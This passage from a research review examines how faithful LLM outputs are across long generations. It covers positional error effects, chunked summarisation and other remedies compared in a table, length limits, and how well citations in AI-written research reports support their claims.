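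In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks with only one correct output, such as multiplying matrices or replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its fixed partner. As in summarisation, the prompt contains everything the model needs, but here a program can score each item exactly. Models were much more accurate early in their outputs than late. However, the program compares items by position, so a single skipped letter can make all the later ones count as wrong.

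An intervention in the DNA task avoids part of that difficulty. The researchers changed some letters a model had already written and had it produce the next letter again. Adding errors made a correct next letter less likely, and correcting errors made it more likely, but by a smaller amount. The share of correct letters in the whole output so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters.

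Length had a separate effect, but 95% of it occurred within the first 67 letters. Adjusting for earlier errors reduced the estimated drop from 0.50 to 0.43, so those errors account for only a small part of the effect of length. The researchers did not vary length directly. A DNA sequence is also far more repetitive than prose, which may explain why mistakes carried over so readily there and so little between the sentences in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*.

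### Summarising in chunks

Yang and colleagues tried four remedies on Wikipedia articles of 7,000 tokens. The averages in the second and fourth columns are calculated from their scores for the five parts.

| Method | First four parts | Last part | All five parts | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 10.3 |
| Summarising in chunks | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 2.0 |
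| Sparse attention (MInference) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 7.0 |
| Training on long outputs (LongWriter) | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 6.5 |
| Context-aware decoding (AdaCAD) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 15.8 |

The chunk method splits the article into pieces of 2,048 tokens, has Llama summarise each one, and merges the partial summaries in stages. It nearly removed the drop in score at the end. Part of this effect may come from merging, which would spread weak passages through the whole text if each partial summary gets worse towards its own end. But the average score also rose, so the summaries probably did improve somewhat, unless claims drawn from a single chunk are easier to match with a single passage.

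Chunking may be a poor choice for relations between entities. If one chunk includes the fact that Ortiz taught Deng and another contains only "the director" and "the founder", the merging step has to identify those two people without the full text. The study did not measure whether the summaries preserved such links.

AdaCAD compares the model's word probabilities with and without the source, then favours words that the source makes more likely. It raised sensitivity, which measures how uneven a summary is, to 15.8, because the first four parts of the summary improved while the last stayed at 0.64. AdaCAD's overall average equals that of chunking. A developer who chose a method by sensitivity alone could therefore reject a real improvement.

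The LongWriter result is hard to explain by length alone. This version of Llama wrote 3,291 words on average, about four times as many as the ordinary version, yet the last part of its text scored higher than the ordinary version's (0.70 compared with 0.64). Its lowest score, 0.63, was in the fourth part.

### Shorter outputs in 2026 tests

More recent work has found mixed results on whether asking for shorter summaries makes them more faithful. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), a length limit lowered the rate of unfaithful summaries from 9.0% to 5.6% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but raised it from 15.7% to 18.2% for Jais-70B.

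*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared concise and verbose answers based on retrieved documents. The concise answers had higher faithfulness scores, but the verbose ones scored higher after a statistical adjustment for length. The paper attributes the original advantage to short answers making fewer claims. However, a score that measures the share of supported claims should not rise merely because there are fewer claims. With 50 answers of each kind, and with length so closely tied to style, the adjustment can hardly separate the effect of length from the effect of style.

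### Reports with citations

The longest texts that current systems write from sources are research reports, which draw on and cite pages the systems find by searching the web. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked reports from 14 models against the cited pages. For all the leading commercial models, at least 80% of citations led to a page on the right topic. The page supported the specific claim less often, in 77% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, and 48% for GPT-5.4. An entity-relationship error can fit this pattern, since a page about the right people and events may not support the report's claims about them.

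The researchers also raised the maximum number of searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150. Support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the pages stayed on topic. The researchers suggest that the models had too much information to combine correctly. The scoring may exaggerate the fall, because it judged each claim against one page at a time and counted a missing fact as a failure. A true sentence that combines facts from two pages would fail against both, and such sentences probably become more common as a model reads more. The experiment varied the amount of searching, not the length of the report, so it does not measure the effect of output length.

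Other scoring methods give much better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on a different benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied where mistakes enter reports written by three open-source systems, in which separate AI agents search, take notes and write. At each stage, they checked whether the agent's input supported its sentences and whether it had passed on the citations. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences in one system and 14.9% in another. In the third system, an agent that combined all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62% of sentences. These agents ran on different models, so the number of documents is not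 the only possible reason for the difference.

A small experiment on the third system, Nvidia's AI-Q, is consistent with this. The agent that writes its final report normally works from notes that combine several sources. When the researchers replaced these notes with extracts from single documents, the share of sentences adequately supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that supported their sentence rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The first gain is not much larger than its margin of error, but the second is clearer.

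Many citation failures are not false statements. In the final reports of the three systems, citations supported 59%, 29% and 7% of the sentences that needed them. Hallucinations, meaning content that the agent's input did not support, made up about 31%, 11% and 95% of the errors. If these shares apply evenly to the failed sentences, about 13%, 8% and 88% of the sentences that needed citations contained hallucinations. The last system, which ran entirely on a small open model, repeatedly attached invented statistics to real sources.

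### Kinds of error, and where they occur

False relations do appear in these reports. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10–20% of the claims in financial reports could not be verified from their citations. One report said that Britain's competition authority closed its investigation of Amazon's marketplace in February 2024, but the cited government page says it closed on 3 November. The authority, the company and the event are all real, and only the qualifier (the date) is wrong.

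*DeepFact* found that research reports sometimes reverse cause and effect or merge separate facts into a misleading claim. Checking citations misses some of these errors, because a claim that combines several documents often has no citation of its own. Experts also struggle to find them. PhD-level specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of hidden test claims in their own fields. Four in five of the test claims contained a deliberate error. The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing evidence from AI agents that disagreed with the current verdicts.

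*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) has separate labels for three errors in summaries of conversations, which are attributing a statement to the wrong speaker, linking statements wrongly and giving them in the wrong order. Recording where each of these errors occurs could show directly whether false relations are concentrated near the end of a summary.

None of these 2026 sources breaks down errors in long prose by position. *LongNovel* covers book-length texts, but it tests how well models detect errors, and its error types are balanced by design. The figures for the last fifth of a summary therefore still come from the four 2024 models that Yang and colleagues compared, and from modified versions of one of them, Llama.
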